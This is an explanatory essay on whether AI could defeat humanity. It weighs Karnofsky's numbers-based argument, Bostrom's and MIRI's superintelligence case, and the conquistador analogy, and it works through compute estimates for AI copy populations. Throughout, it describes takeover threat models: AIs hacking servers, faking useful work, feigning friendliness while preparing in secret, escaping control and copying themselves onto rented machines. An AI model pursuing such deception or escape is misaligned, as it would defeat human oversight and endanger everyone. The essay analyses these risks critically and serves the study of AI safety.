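# Could AI defeat all of humanity? The case, the objections and the argument for caution

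## What it means to say AI could defeat humanity

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), published *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* on his blog, Cold Takes, in June 2022. He wrote the post to open a series on what people could do about the dangers of advanced AI. It argues that if AI systems of the kind he describes aimed, for whatever reason, to defeat humanity, they could succeed against the combined forces of the entire world. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, includes the post among its recorded readings.

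Holden Karnofsky uses "defeat" literally, to mean that all of us could be "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained". The term does not cover AI that only manipulates people subtly or leaves them less informed. A country where nobody can tell a real photograph from a fake has a serious problem, but it has not been defeated in this sense, because its people still have the means to address it.

### Defeat, extinction and disempowerment

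AI could defeat humanity without killing everyone. In Karnofsky's sense, humanity would have lost if machines under AI control held the whole human population in guarded settlements, even if people were fed and in good health. Extinction is one possible form of defeat and the hardest to bring about, because it requires the death of every human, including any on a remote island or in a submarine. An engineered disease that spared nobody would be an example.

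Disempowerment is a broader term than defeat. It means that humans permanently lose the ability to decide their own future, whether through an attack or gradually. Suppose governments and companies handed one decision after another to AI systems because the systems made better decisions, and later found that they could not reclaim any of those decisions. Humans would then have permanently lost control without being attacked. Karnofsky uses both terms. He introduces the series as being about AI systems "disempowering humans entirely", then narrows the post to outright defeat.

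A related term is existential risk. Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, defined it in a March 2022 talk as the risk of an event that could destroy the entire future and all the potential of the human species. Permanent captivity would qualify, even if eight billion people were still alive.

### Misuse and misaligned AI

AI can cause harm in pursuit of a person's goals or its own. Misuse is when people use AI to do harm, as when an amateur gets a chatbot's help in making a dangerous virus. In July 2025, in the interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, suggested to Karnofsky that the newest models had begun to give amateurs some help of this sort, though probably not enough for anyone who wasn't already very close to being able to make such a virus.

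The other case is misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. In one scenario on Cold Takes, a company runs a large number of AIs to make money. The AIs find security holes in the company's servers and fake the signs of profitable work while using the machines as a headquarters for their own plans.

Karnofsky wrote the post partly because he thought people treated these two cases as one. He observed that many readers accept that AI could be dangerous but instinctively picture a human villain, and find the idea of AI itself going to war comical. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. An AI that does exactly what its user wants is no protection against a user who wants something terrible. Karnofsky raised that worry too in the 80,000 Hours interview, asking whether advanced AI might be "too loyal to us" and so put psychopaths in charge. The 2022 thesis,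 however, concerns only misaligned AI.

### The kind of AI in question

The systems Karnofsky had in mind did not exist when he wrote. Elsewhere on Cold Takes he calls them PASTA, short for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. By this he means AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He thought it more likely than not that someone would develop such AI this century, and gave it more than a 10% chance within about 15 years. For the argument about defeat, he asks readers to picture what is usually called "human-level AI", a system with no body that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do. Karnofsky thinks the danger does not depend on superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every mental task.

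Karnofsky argues that AIs could come to rival humans in number because training an AI model costs much more than running a copy of it. A model is essentially a very large set of numbers. To train it, developers have computers work through enormous quantities of text and practice tasks and adjust the numbers little by little until the output improves. This is slow and expensive, and it produces one finished model. Running the model means using those finished numbers to do a piece of work, and anyone with enough hardware can run many copies at once. Karnofsky compares this to Windows, which cost Microsoft a great deal to develop but costs a customer very little to run.

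The second idea is that of an agent, an AI that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using software tools, with little human direction. A simple chatbot, by contrast, answers a message and stops. If a manager told an agent to cut a firm's computing bill, it might read the invoices, compare suppliers, open an account with a cheaper one and move the firm's data across. Karnofsky's scenarios all involve agents, since his AIs trade on financial markets, rent servers and recruit human helpers. He notes that most of this needs no physical presence. Customers who rent server time from Amazon, for example, do not generally have to turn up in person.

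### Why the argument assumes hostile AIs

In this post, Karnofsky asks what would happen if "for some weird reason" humans consistently designed AIs that had human-like research and planning abilities and coordinated with each other to try to overthrow humanity. He does not try to show that any AI would attack anyone, and he concedes that the scenario will feel "wacky" to people who find it hard to imagine.

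The question of AI's strength comes first because the debate over its motives is long and unsettled, and a reader who gets stuck in that debate never reaches the question of strength. Defence planners similarly count a neighbour's tanks before they consider whether the neighbour means to invade. Karnofsky left the motives to later posts.

The premise does assume a great deal, however. It supposes that AIs in general, rather than one faulty program, are hostile and act together, including the ones people would want to call on for help. Karnofsky uses this to answer the objection that a balance of power would protect everyone if many companies and governments had their own AIs. On his premise, the AIs would be on one side and the humans on the other, so the outcome would depend on each side's total numbers and resources. Someone who expects AIs to fall out with each other or side with their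 owners is rejecting the premise, perhaps rightly, rather than refuting the conditional claim.

Three years later, in the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky guessed that many of the obstacles to a takeover would involve coordination, for example between AIs at different companies. He added that if almost all AIs were trying to take over, even for different reasons, people would be in "a whole tonne of trouble". So he still held the conditional claim, but he now treated coordination, which he had earlier assumed, as something the AIs would have to achieve.

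### Four separate questions

It is easy to hear "AI could defeat humanity" as a prediction. It answers only the first of these questions:

- Could AI do it, if it tried?
- Would it try?
- How likely is it to happen?
- What should people do in the meantime?

The third depends on the first two, and also on whether anyone builds such AI at all. Roughly:

chance of defeat = (chance that someone builds such AI) × (chance that the AIs try, if built) × (chance that they succeed, if they try)

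Karnofsky's post is about the last term, the chance that AI would succeed if it tried to defeat humanity. Two people can agree on that chance and still disagree by a factor of fifty about the overall danger, because they disagree about how likely AI is to try. In an invented example, the chance of building such AI is 50% and the chance of success is 90%. The overall chance of defeat is then 0.45% if the chance of an attempt is 1%, and 22.5% if the chance of an attempt is 50%.

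An AI that expected to lose would have a reason to wait. Karnofsky compares this to a revolution, in which discontented people mostly avoid doomed, isolated attacks until they see a real chance of winning. If this is right, an AI becomes more likely to try to defeat humanity as its chance of success rises, and good behaviour by weak systems is limited evidence about how strong ones would behave.

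Karnofsky's position shows that the answer to the fourth question does not follow automatically from the answers to the others. The 80,000 Hours summary of the interview puts his odds of things going well at roughly 50%, even if humanity stays reckless. He also said there that if everyone thought as he did, the world would probably pause AI development and require a really strong safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) before anyone went further. Yet he works for a company that builds advanced AI. He says that too many of its competitors have no wish to slow down, so if the cautious people withdrew, progress would slow only slightly and the others would welcome their withdrawal.

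### "Why wouldn't it be?"

Even so, Karnofsky thinks that if AI could defeat humanity, that is enough to change how people should approach the remaining questions. He wrote on Cold Takes that few things in the world could end civilisation if they "tried", and that if people are going to create one, the question should be "not 'Why would this be dangerous?' but 'Why wouldn't it be?'" He wants a positive reason to believe that such a system is safe, and does not think that others must first explain how it would become hostile. A footnote adds that the reader must also accept that AI able to do most of what humans do to advance science and technology could arrive this century.

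Karnofsky predicted that he and anyone who rejects the claim that AI could defeat humanity would be "miscommunicating" in almost any conversation about AI, because they would mean different things by the word. Someone who thinks of AI as a powerful but ordinary technology will weigh its benefits against job losses or propaganda, and will reasonably expect society to fix the problems as they appear. Karnofsky favours that approach for nearly all technologies. He regards unemployment, misinformation and injustice as real concerns, but he wrote that if they were the biggest ones, he would probably still be working to help people in low-income countries, as he did for much of his career. Civilisation has survived world wars and drastic changes in how people live without seeming to come very close to collapse, and in his view only something able to overpower it would justify so much effort on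 a speculative future technology. Someone who does not believe AI could do this will find most of his priorities out of proportion.

Karnofsky's thesis risks being circular. He says he worries about AI powerful enough to make total defeat a real possibility, and if that were his whole description, the thesis would be true by definition. But he also describes the AI independently, by the work it can do, which is whatever a person could do remotely from a computer. People can dispute whether that much ability would be enough to defeat humanity. They can also reject the thesis and still fear AI a good deal, since a disaster could kill millions of people and leave humanity in charge. The miscommunication may therefore be less widespread than Karnofsky expected.

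### Karnofsky's position and interests

Karnofsky led Open Philanthropy for seven years, and during that time he spent four years on the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In January 2025 he joined one of its main rivals, Anthropic, as a member of the "technical staff". The company had not announced the appointment but confirmed it to Mathews and Goldman (2025), who reported it in Fortune. He was still working there in early 2026, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*

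His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president and co-founded the company in 2021, so the family connection predates the 2022 post. In July 2025, Wiblin put the family's stake in the tens or conceivably hundreds of millions of dollars, a figure that is now far too low. Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders*, which draws on Anthropic's filing before its 2026 public offering, gives Amodei's holding as about 241.4 million shares. At the $83 offer price reported in Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, those shares are worth about $20 billion, before subtracting the roughly $260 million of stock that each co-founder planned to sell. All seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, a commitment that WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values at $112 billion in total. If Amodei does so, she would keep about $4 billion.

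Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that the concern about bias was "totally legitimate". He said he had never cared about money but did not expect anyone to believe him. He said people should judge whether his arguments make sense while allowing for the ways his views might be distorted. The case that AIs could overpower humanity is easier to judge this way because it rests on public estimates and on reasoning that outsiders can check, although a technology that powerful would also be extremely valuable to own. His defence of working at Anthropic depends much more on his own judgement of the company and its competitors, so his financial interest is a stronger reason for caution there.

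## The view that one far superior mind would win

Unlike Karnofsky's argument, the older and better-known one depends on superintelligence. In it, a single AI system becomes so much more capable than people that they would lose to it whatever their weapons or numbers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set this out in *Superintelligence* (2014). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on the problem for two decades, made the case again for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

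### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom's sixth chapter is about the abilities an AI would need to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a guide to the chapter for an online reading group, lists six of them, which he calls cognitive superpowers:

- Intelligence amplification, or improving itself. The AI does the research that makes it more capable.
- Strategizing. It makes plans that reach distant goals and overcome opposition.
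- Social manipulation. It wins support, steers people towards the actions it wants and talks its way out of their control.
- Hacking. It steals money, hardware and infrastructure, or breaks out of the computers that confine it.
- Technology research. It invents what it needs for military force, surveillance or space transport.
- Economic productivity. It earns money and spends it on the takeover.

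Bostrom counts an AI's ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of global civilisation combined. A program that hacks better than any human expert would not qualify if the world's security teams, with their own software, could keep up with it. It is hard to see how humanity could beat an opponent that out-planned and out-invented all of it together, so the main dispute is over whether an AI would ever become that capable.

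Bostrom thinks an AI could start with a few of these abilities and use them to acquire the rest. An AI that was excellent at AI research but hopeless with people could build itself social skills. Members of the reading group pointed out in *Superintelligence 8* that a very persuasive AI could get human researchers to improve it, and perhaps a very rich one could too. Hacking brings in money and computers, and an AI with more computers can do more research.

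His takeover story has four stages. People build a "seed" AI that gradually becomes useful for improving itself. The AI then takes over most of that work and improves very quickly, picking up whatever superpowers it lacked. Next it prepares in secret, pretending to be friendly and escaping human control if it has to. Finally it acts openly, perhaps by killing people at the outset so that they cannot resist.

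People can interfere with these conversions, however. When someone in the reading group worried that an AI could trade its way to a large share of the world's wealth, another member replied that governments would close the stock markets rather than let one trader dominate them. Bostrom's stage of secret preparation is meant to avoid this sort of reaction, but an AI that keeps its gains small enough to escape notice also gathers power more slowly, which gives people more time to find it.

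### Why the gap might be so wide

*The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 position statement, starts from the claim that AI progress has no ceiling at the human level. Its main example is the board game Go. In about a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one to the best. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games and far surpassed every human player within three days.

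MIRI also gives physical reasons. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and computers can hold far more in memory. Developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the width of the human birth canal held back the evolution of larger brains. An AI could also redesign itself, and each improvement might help it make the next one, which is how an intelligence explosion would begin. The transistor figure only compares the speed of components, and a program may need many more operations than a brain to reach the same conclusion. But MIRI notes that current systems already write prose and code orders of magnitude faster than any person.

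Go suits computers unusually well because a program can learn it by playing against itself, as AlphaGo Zero did, and can play millions of games in a few days without any contact with the outside world. MIRI's other example, predicting the shapes of proteins, is closer to ordinary science, and the programs that do it learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades working out. These examples are good evidence that AI need not stop at the human level, but weaker evidence that it could pass that level within days in a field where the data do not exist yet.

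Soares expects a superintelligence to win with technology that people have not foreseen. In a CNN report that Scripps News carried in September 2026, he said that the worry was an AI that could "start from almost nothing and wind up with its own nukes", or with something more advanced, rather than one that takes existing nuclear weapons. He said that an AI that wanted more computers and did not care about people would by default make the world unlivable for them, even if it did not hate anyone.

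The history of technology gives this view some support. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2024) recalls Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff of the American armed forces at the end of the Second World War. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well, but he predicted, "as an expert in explosives", that the atomic bomb would never go off. To someone without the relevant physics, it seems impossible that bringing together two inert lumps of metal could destroy a city. But the people who understood the physics still needed years, enormous factories and more than 100,000 workers to build a bomb.

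### The chess argument

Someone who plays chess against a far stronger opponent can be confident of losing without knowing how. If they could predict each of the opponent's moves, they would play just as well. Yudkowsky has long used this comparison to explain why he can forecast humanity's defeat without describing the plan that would bring it about.

The Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, puts numbers on this. If an opponent's rating is D points higher than yours, your expected score per game, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth ½, is

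expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

Under the Elo formula, a gap of 400 points gives the weaker player an expected score of about 0.09 per game, and a gap of 800 points about 0.01. The formula doesn't take openings or tactics into account. MIRI makes a related point about goals using Stockfish, the top chess program. If an opponent blocks one of Stockfish's plans, the program switches at once to another, so defending against one particular plan gives little protection.

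The forecast is reliable because chess has fixed rules, both players can see the whole board and they start with equal pieces. Skill matters less when the pieces are unequal. A strong player without a queen may lose to a much weaker one, and a player with only a king cannot win at all, because a lone king cannot give checkmate. Humanity would start with the armies, factories and power stations, while a newly built AI would have whatever its developers had connected it to.

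Hidden information also helps the weaker side. A good poker player wins over a thousand hands but often loses a single one, because nobody can see the other players' cards. An AI that tried to overthrow humanity might get only one attempt, and it could not be sure which of its preparations people had noticed or whether they were testing it. Bostrom's patient and secretive AI would wait for better odds, unless waiting was too risky.

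Physical experiments also take time. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade, but they expect the acceleration to be uneven. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology would speed up most, because researchers can advance them by reasoning or simulation. Drug development and high-energy physics would speed up less, because they need slow or expensive experiments. A superintelligence that depended on new weapons would often face the same delays.

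Human institutions are also slow, which favours the AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare tenfold technological acceleration to a century of ordinary progress in which people were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions would have far less time to think than the AI, and even capable ones make serious mistakes when rushed.

People, unlike chess pieces, can change sides, so an AI that began with almost nothing might recruit an army. Some defenders of the view therefore use the Spanish conquests as their analogy instead of chess.

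### Cortés, Pizarro and the small force that won

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who stressed that he was not a historian, wrote the best-known version of this comparison, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), for the research group AI Impacts. It describes three campaigns. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and by August 1521 the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, had fallen. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took its emperor hostage. Afonso de Albuquerque had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers and in several battles against enemies with more cannon.

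Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can sometimes conquer a large region with technology and cunning only somewhat better than the defenders'. He was disputing the idea that an AI starting in a laboratory would need almost godlike powers to overcome the rest of the world. In a talk that June, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he described conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings allies for the next battle. An AI might begin similarly, by advising one group of humans in a conflict with another.

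Historians put much more weight on the allies. Less than 1% of the attackers at the siege of Tenochtitlan were Spaniards, according to Matthew Restall in Oxford University Press' *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (2021), and most of the others were Nahuas, many of them subjects of the Aztec empire. After the defenders captured 68 Spaniards in one battle in June 1521, tens of thousands of the allies went home. They came back in July, when the city was close to falling. They were judging for themselves who would win, and the Spaniards could not have taken the city without them.

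Cortés's most important ally was Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades and fought him before joining him. The archaeologist David Carballo explains in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the Tlaxcalans expected a better result than they got because, in their world, a victorious city demanded tribute and otherwise left its subjects to run their own affairs. Spain, however, was beginning to build an empire that ruled directly. Tlaxcala kept some autonomy for the rest of the century, but its leaders had helped establish a power they had not understood.

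This part of the story supports the fear of AI in one respect. People might help an AI against their rivals, expecting a familiar arrangement, and discover too late that it had different goals. But the attacker also needs a population already divided by serious grievances and willing to fight beside a stranger. An AI would not have that advantage if people saw it as a common enemy.

Disease is the other main explanation for the conquests. In a comment under the AI Impacts essay, Matthew Barnett argued that Old World diseases, above all smallpox, were the chief cause and that technology and strategy mattered relatively little. He added that Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century because Africans had immunity to the same diseases. *Emergence of epidemic diseases*, a medical review, also calls smallpox the "pivotal factor" in Cortés's victory.

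Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Afonso's success, and that Cortés and Pizarro faced impossible odds even after the epidemics. If the defenders outnumbered the Spaniards by 10,000 to one and disease killed 90% of the defenders, the ratio would still be 1,000 to one. Another commenter suggested that the two men's underlying disagreement was about what such losses do to a society. If the survivors can no longer organise themselves, a state that loses 90% of its people might lose 99.9% of its power. The effective ratio would then be ten to one, and a Spanish victory would be much less surprising.

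The figures for Mexico suggest that the first epidemic was smaller than this. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention*, another medical review, estimates that smallpox killed between a fifth and a third of 25 million people within six months. Much of the population collapse came after the conquest. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002) attributes a further 7 to 17 million deaths to epidemics that began in 1545 and 1576. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520, after Cortés had made his alliance with Tlaxcala and taken the Aztec emperor hostage. So disease probably does not explain how he got that far, but it killed Aztec leaders and weakened the defenders before the final siege. In Peru, by contrast, an epidemic killed the Inca emperor and his heir and set off a civil war before Pizarro arrived.

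Kokotajlo at first wrote that his conclusion held "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", but he withdrew this caveat after reading three long histories. The caveat seems right to me for the Americas, but it gives optimists little reassurance, because a world changing rapidly under the influence of AI might be chaotic too. Barnett concluded instead that people should study whether an AI could create pandemics. The Spaniards brought smallpox by accident, though, and an AI would have to produce such a disease on purpose.

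The conquests also took longer than the story suggests. Restall counts another 26 years of campaigns in and around the former Aztec empire. Covey (2019), in *Reading between the Lines at Cajamarca*, criticises popular accounts that treat Pizarro's capture of the emperor as a battle of world-changing significance, when it was one moment in a drawn-out conquest. Pringle (2010), in *Francisco Pizarro’s Forgotten Army?*, reports on a study of Inca cemeteries near Lima which suggests that native fighters fought on the Spanish side in Peru too, perhaps in large numbers.

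Famous victories are also a biased sample. In Manila in 1603, the Spanish commander Luis Pérez Dasmariñas led a small force against a larger group of Chinese rebels, telling his men that 25 soldiers were enough for all of China. The rebels killed him, as Origins' *The Fall of Tenochtitlan* recounts. When someone asked Kokotajlo about conquistadors who failed, he said he knew of perhaps six to twelve parties that had wandered around the Americas and starved, but did not have a full answer for the rest of the world.

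The comparison is weakest as evidence about intelligence, because the Spaniards were no more intelligent than the Aztecs. Kokotajlo guessed that the Spaniards had better strategy and diplomacy because they had done this sort of thing before, and the author Kim MacQuarrie made a similar point to World History Encyclopedia about their practice of seizing rulers. Restall, whose views ICT reported, rejects superior cunning as an explanation and instead names disease, local rivalries and steel. If he is right, the conquests show that a small group can overthrow a large state with a modest technical lead and a good deal of luck, but they show very little about what greater intelligence would add.

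### Is intelligence the same as power?

*Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book in which the computer scientist Ernest Davis made this objection. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity made humans the dominant species. Davis answered that much larger increases earlier in evolution had produced no such jump in power. Bostrom compared the relation of a superintelligence to a human with that of a human to a mouse, and Davis asked, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" Elephants have far larger brains than mice but do not rule over them.

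Members of the reading group took the point further, noting that people 20,000 years ago had roughly our brains but none of our power, which came from language, writing and knowledge built up over many generations. Yet those people had already spread to regions and climates that chimpanzees never reached. AI systems learn from a large part of what humans have written, so they would start with much of that knowledge. Davis's objection shows that more brain does not guarantee more power, but an AI would have advantages that early humans lacked.

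A stronger form of the objection is that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. Suppose a research project spends 60% of its time on thinking and 40% on waiting for experiments. If an AI did the thinking instantly, the project would still take 40% as long, so it would finish only two and a half times faster. After that, more intelligence would help only if it shortened the experiments or made some unnecessary. Nielsen takes this seriously. He notes that science depends on many facts that somebody has to observe, some over long periods, and that on this view "an army of super-Einsteins may help surprisingly little". He still expects superintelligence to remove many of today's bottlenecks, for example by using robots to gather more data, although new ones would appear.

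Knowledge may also be useless without materials. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, told CNN that designs for chemical weapons are already public. He said the weapons are rare because laws and policing control the supply chains. Soares answers that people might themselves build the physical means a superintelligence lacked, such as robots able to make factories and more robots, and pass a point of no return without noticing. If so, a superintelligence's chances would depend heavily on how much of the physical economy people had handed over to machines before it acted.

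### A threat with no stated mechanism

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to the form of the argument. "Scientific claims require falsifiability precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments," she said in the report Scripps News carried. If proponents answer every obstacle by saying that a superintelligence would find a way round it, no observation could count against their claim. Xing calls this "handwaving". He thinks it is acceptable in conversation or debate, but that anyone proposing laws must supply a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences.

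Nielsen agrees that it is reasonable to ask for details. When Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, they explained which materials would undergo fission and how this could lead to an explosion. But Nielsen describes three "persuasion paradoxes" that make it difficult to give a similar explanation for superintelligence. If a person can describe a route to extinction in detail, finding it did not take superhuman intelligence. A truly convincing warning would lead people to act, which might prevent the disaster it described. The most direct way to convince anyone is to publish a detailed plan for killing everybody, which most people are wisely reluctant to do.

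Nielsen's points explain why a real danger might lack a detailed account, but they are not evidence that the danger is real. Someone who feared any other invisible and infinitely cunning enemy could make the same points. The worry about publishing dangerous plans is easier to address than Nielsen's other two, because researchers can show details to a few trusted experts in private or discuss the obstacles in general terms, as RAND has done for several possible routes to extinction.

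Chess players can forecast a loss without naming the moves because they have records of millions of games. There are no records of wars between humans and superintelligences, so Yudkowsky and Soares cannot be as certain of their forecast. Researchers can still test the claims it relies on by measuring how much AI shortens laboratory work that needs real experiments, and how often a more capable system beats a less capable one that starts with many more resources but can see only part of what its opponent is doing. If large advantages in ability kept failing to overcome modest disadvantages in resources, that would count against the view that one superior mind would win.

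## The view that many human-level AIs would be enough

Karnofsky thinks AIs could defeat humanity without being smarter than people, as long as there were enough of them. His argument avoids most of the doubts about whether one mind could outthink the whole world, but it depends on estimates of how many AIs there would be and how fast their number would grow.

### From one model to hundreds of millions

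Karnofsky argues on Cold Takes that whoever trains the first human-level AI will already have enough hardware to run a huge number of copies, because running a model takes much less computing power than training it. In his scenario, the copies do skilled work, and the money they earn pays for more hardware. Some of them look for ways to run more copies on the same hardware, and the added copies can then do more research. He thinks the AIs could reach a population of billions, with a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one.

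The unit of computing here is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 FLOP and that running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second. A year has about 32 million seconds, so:

10^30 FLOP ÷ 10^14 FLOP per second = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million years

The computing power used to train the model could therefore run 300 million copies for a year. The copies would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population of about 5 billion. They would outnumber the active and reserve members of the American armed forces by more than 100 to one.

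The 6% figure is too low in one respect, because the copies do not sleep. A full-time worker works perhaps 2,000 hours a year, while a copy that never stops works almost 8,800, so 300 million copies would work as many hours as about 1.3 billion full-time workers. The number of copies that could run at once depends on how long the training took. If the developer finished training in four months, it must have had enough hardware to run 900 million copies at once.

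### Where the inputs come from

Karnofsky based both figures on the "biological anchors" report, which Ajeya Cotra, then his colleague at Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2020. Cotra estimated how much computing human-level AI would need by comparing it with the human brain. Her central estimate for running such an AI was about 10^15 FLOP per second. A brain working at that rate for 30 years would perform about 10^24 FLOP. Since machines learn much less efficiently than people, she expected training to take far more, and she estimated how much more under several assumptions.

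Karnofsky wanted a case in which the AI arrives fairly soon, around 2036. He assumed that running each copy would take a tenth of the computing in Cotra's central estimate. His figure for training, 10^30 FLOP, is about ten times what she expected to be available by 2036 and near the low end of what she thought might be necessary. If each copy instead needed 10^15 FLOP per second to run, the computing used for training would be enough to run 32 million copies for a year. He says that using all of Cotra's central estimates would give a larger population, because the AI would arrive later and take much more computing to train.

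No developer has yet come close to using 10^30 FLOP to train a model, as far as public estimates show. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates that xAI used about 5×10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, released in 2025. That is 2,000 times less than Karnofsky assumed. If each copy needed as much computing to run as he assumed, it would be enough to run only about 160,000 copies for a year.

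| Computing used in training (FLOP) | Cost of running one copy (FLOP per second) | Copy-years |
|---|---|---|
| 10^30 (Karnofsky) | 10^14 (Karnofsky) | 300 million |
| 10^30 | 10^15 (Cotra's central estimate) | 32 million |
| 5×10^26 (Grok 4) | 10^14 | 160,000 |
| 2.1×10^25 (GPT-4) | 10^14 | 6,700 |

MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, report that the computing used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. If that continued, a training run would reach 10^30 FLOP about five years after Grok 4. They forecast slower growth over the coming decade, about 2.5-fold a year, because of limits such as electricity supply. At that rate it would take about eight years, which is still before 2036.

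The size of the first population therefore depends on when human-level AI arrives. If a developer built it with 10^28 FLOP, the same calculation would give about 3 million copy-years. If human-level AI arrives very soon, it should start with far fewer copies than Karnofsky estimated, unless it also takes much less compute to run.

### What it costs to run a worker today

In Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025), Denain, Ho and Sevilla tried to estimate how many AI workers one company could already run. They based the estimate on tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. OpenAI's GPT-5 probably needed between 100 and 600 billion FLOP to produce each token, and the company seemed to have the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models. They combined an estimate from these figures with one from the number of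 ChatGPT messages and arrived at about 19 trillion tokens a day.

The number of tokens in a day's work is harder to estimate. People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in eight hours, and on that basis OpenAI had the equivalent of about 80 million workers. But GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that took a person an hour, which gives between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated 7 million, with a 90% chance that the true figure was between 400,000 and about 300 million.

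The software tasks also provide a check on Karnofsky's estimate of the computing power needed to run a human-level AI. At those rates, an AI that worked as fast as a person would use between 3×10^12 and 1.7×10^14 FLOP per second. His figure of 10^14 is near the top of this range, so it does not favour the AIs. Milkweed's *Compute as People* estimates that one H100 can do an hour of expert labour in half an hour. Combined with Epoch AI's figure for the useful computing that each chip does, this implies about 1.2×10^14 FLOP per second, close to Karnofsky's figure.

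These estimates share the weakness of covering only tasks the models can already do. If a task is beyond a model, extra tokens may not help at all, so an AI able to do everything a remote worker does might need much more computing per hour of work. Epoch AI warns that OpenAI could not actually replace 7 million people. Agents also do a narrow range of work. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions agents took through Anthropic's public interface, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

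Companies also have more hardware than they need for a single training run. According to Epoch AI's figures, the chips that OpenAI used to serve its customers in 2025 could do as much computing in 50 days as xAI used to train Grok 4. If each copy needs as much computing as Karnofsky assumes, those chips could keep about 1.2 million copies running continuously. Karnofsky bases the number of copies on the computing used for a training run, which would have left out most of these.

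Anthropic has published a count of the AI agents working on its most-used internal platform. In August 2026, about 30,000 were doing research and engineering there at any given time, according to Raj in *AI is now building AI*. That is more than the roughly 10,000 people Epoch AI had counted at all the frontier AI companies together a year earlier. But an agent is not equivalent to an employee, and Anthropic said that its AI, Claude, did not yet work fully autonomously in any area of research the company measured. The count also leaves out all agents run by Anthropic's customers.

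### How fast the number could grow

Even a population of 160,000 could become very large if it grew quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the number of AIs of a given ability that the world can run is growing about 25-fold a year. Lower running costs account for a roughly tenfold increase, and more chips multiply that by 2.5. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reported in September 2026 that the cost of a given level of performance had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, a rate similar to MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate for running costs.

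Growing 25-fold a year, 160,000 copies would become more than 5 billion in a little over three years. At fivefold a year, the rate in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, it would take more than six years. So if the trend held, starting with 160,000 copies instead of Karnofsky's 300 million would delay the AIs by a few years.

The trend might not hold, and the loop in which AIs pay for their own expansion is weaker than it first appears. Karnofsky suggests that each copy might have the skills of an unusually well-paid person, such as a scientist or a trader, but 300 million new traders could not all earn a trader's salary. Competition would push the price of their work down towards the cost of running them. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer would cost $50 to $100 for a debugging job that GPT-5 could already do for $1 to $10. AIs with plenty of money could outbid other customers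 for chips, but the world's total supply would still grow only as fast as factories could make more.

Most of the growth therefore has to come from better software. Karnofsky's feedback loop matters most here, because AIs could do the software research themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a roughly even chance that such a loop would speed up over time instead of fading out.

Karnofsky expects people to make most of the copies themselves, because running more AIs would be profitable. He also considers a world in which people deliberately limit human-level AI to a small share of the available hardware. A single AI could then break into a few servers, copy itself, find some human helpers and rent more machines, and it might look like an ordinary trading firm to anyone watching. He describes this situation with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting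 for sparks". Limiting the number of AIs would reduce the number of potential attackers, but it would also leave a lot of spare computing power for any AI that escaped.

### Another planet and a country of geniuses

Karnofsky asks readers to imagine skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the Internet. They are about as numerous as we are, and their number is growing fast. He thinks we would be worried, and that we should be just as worried about a large population of AIs without bodies.

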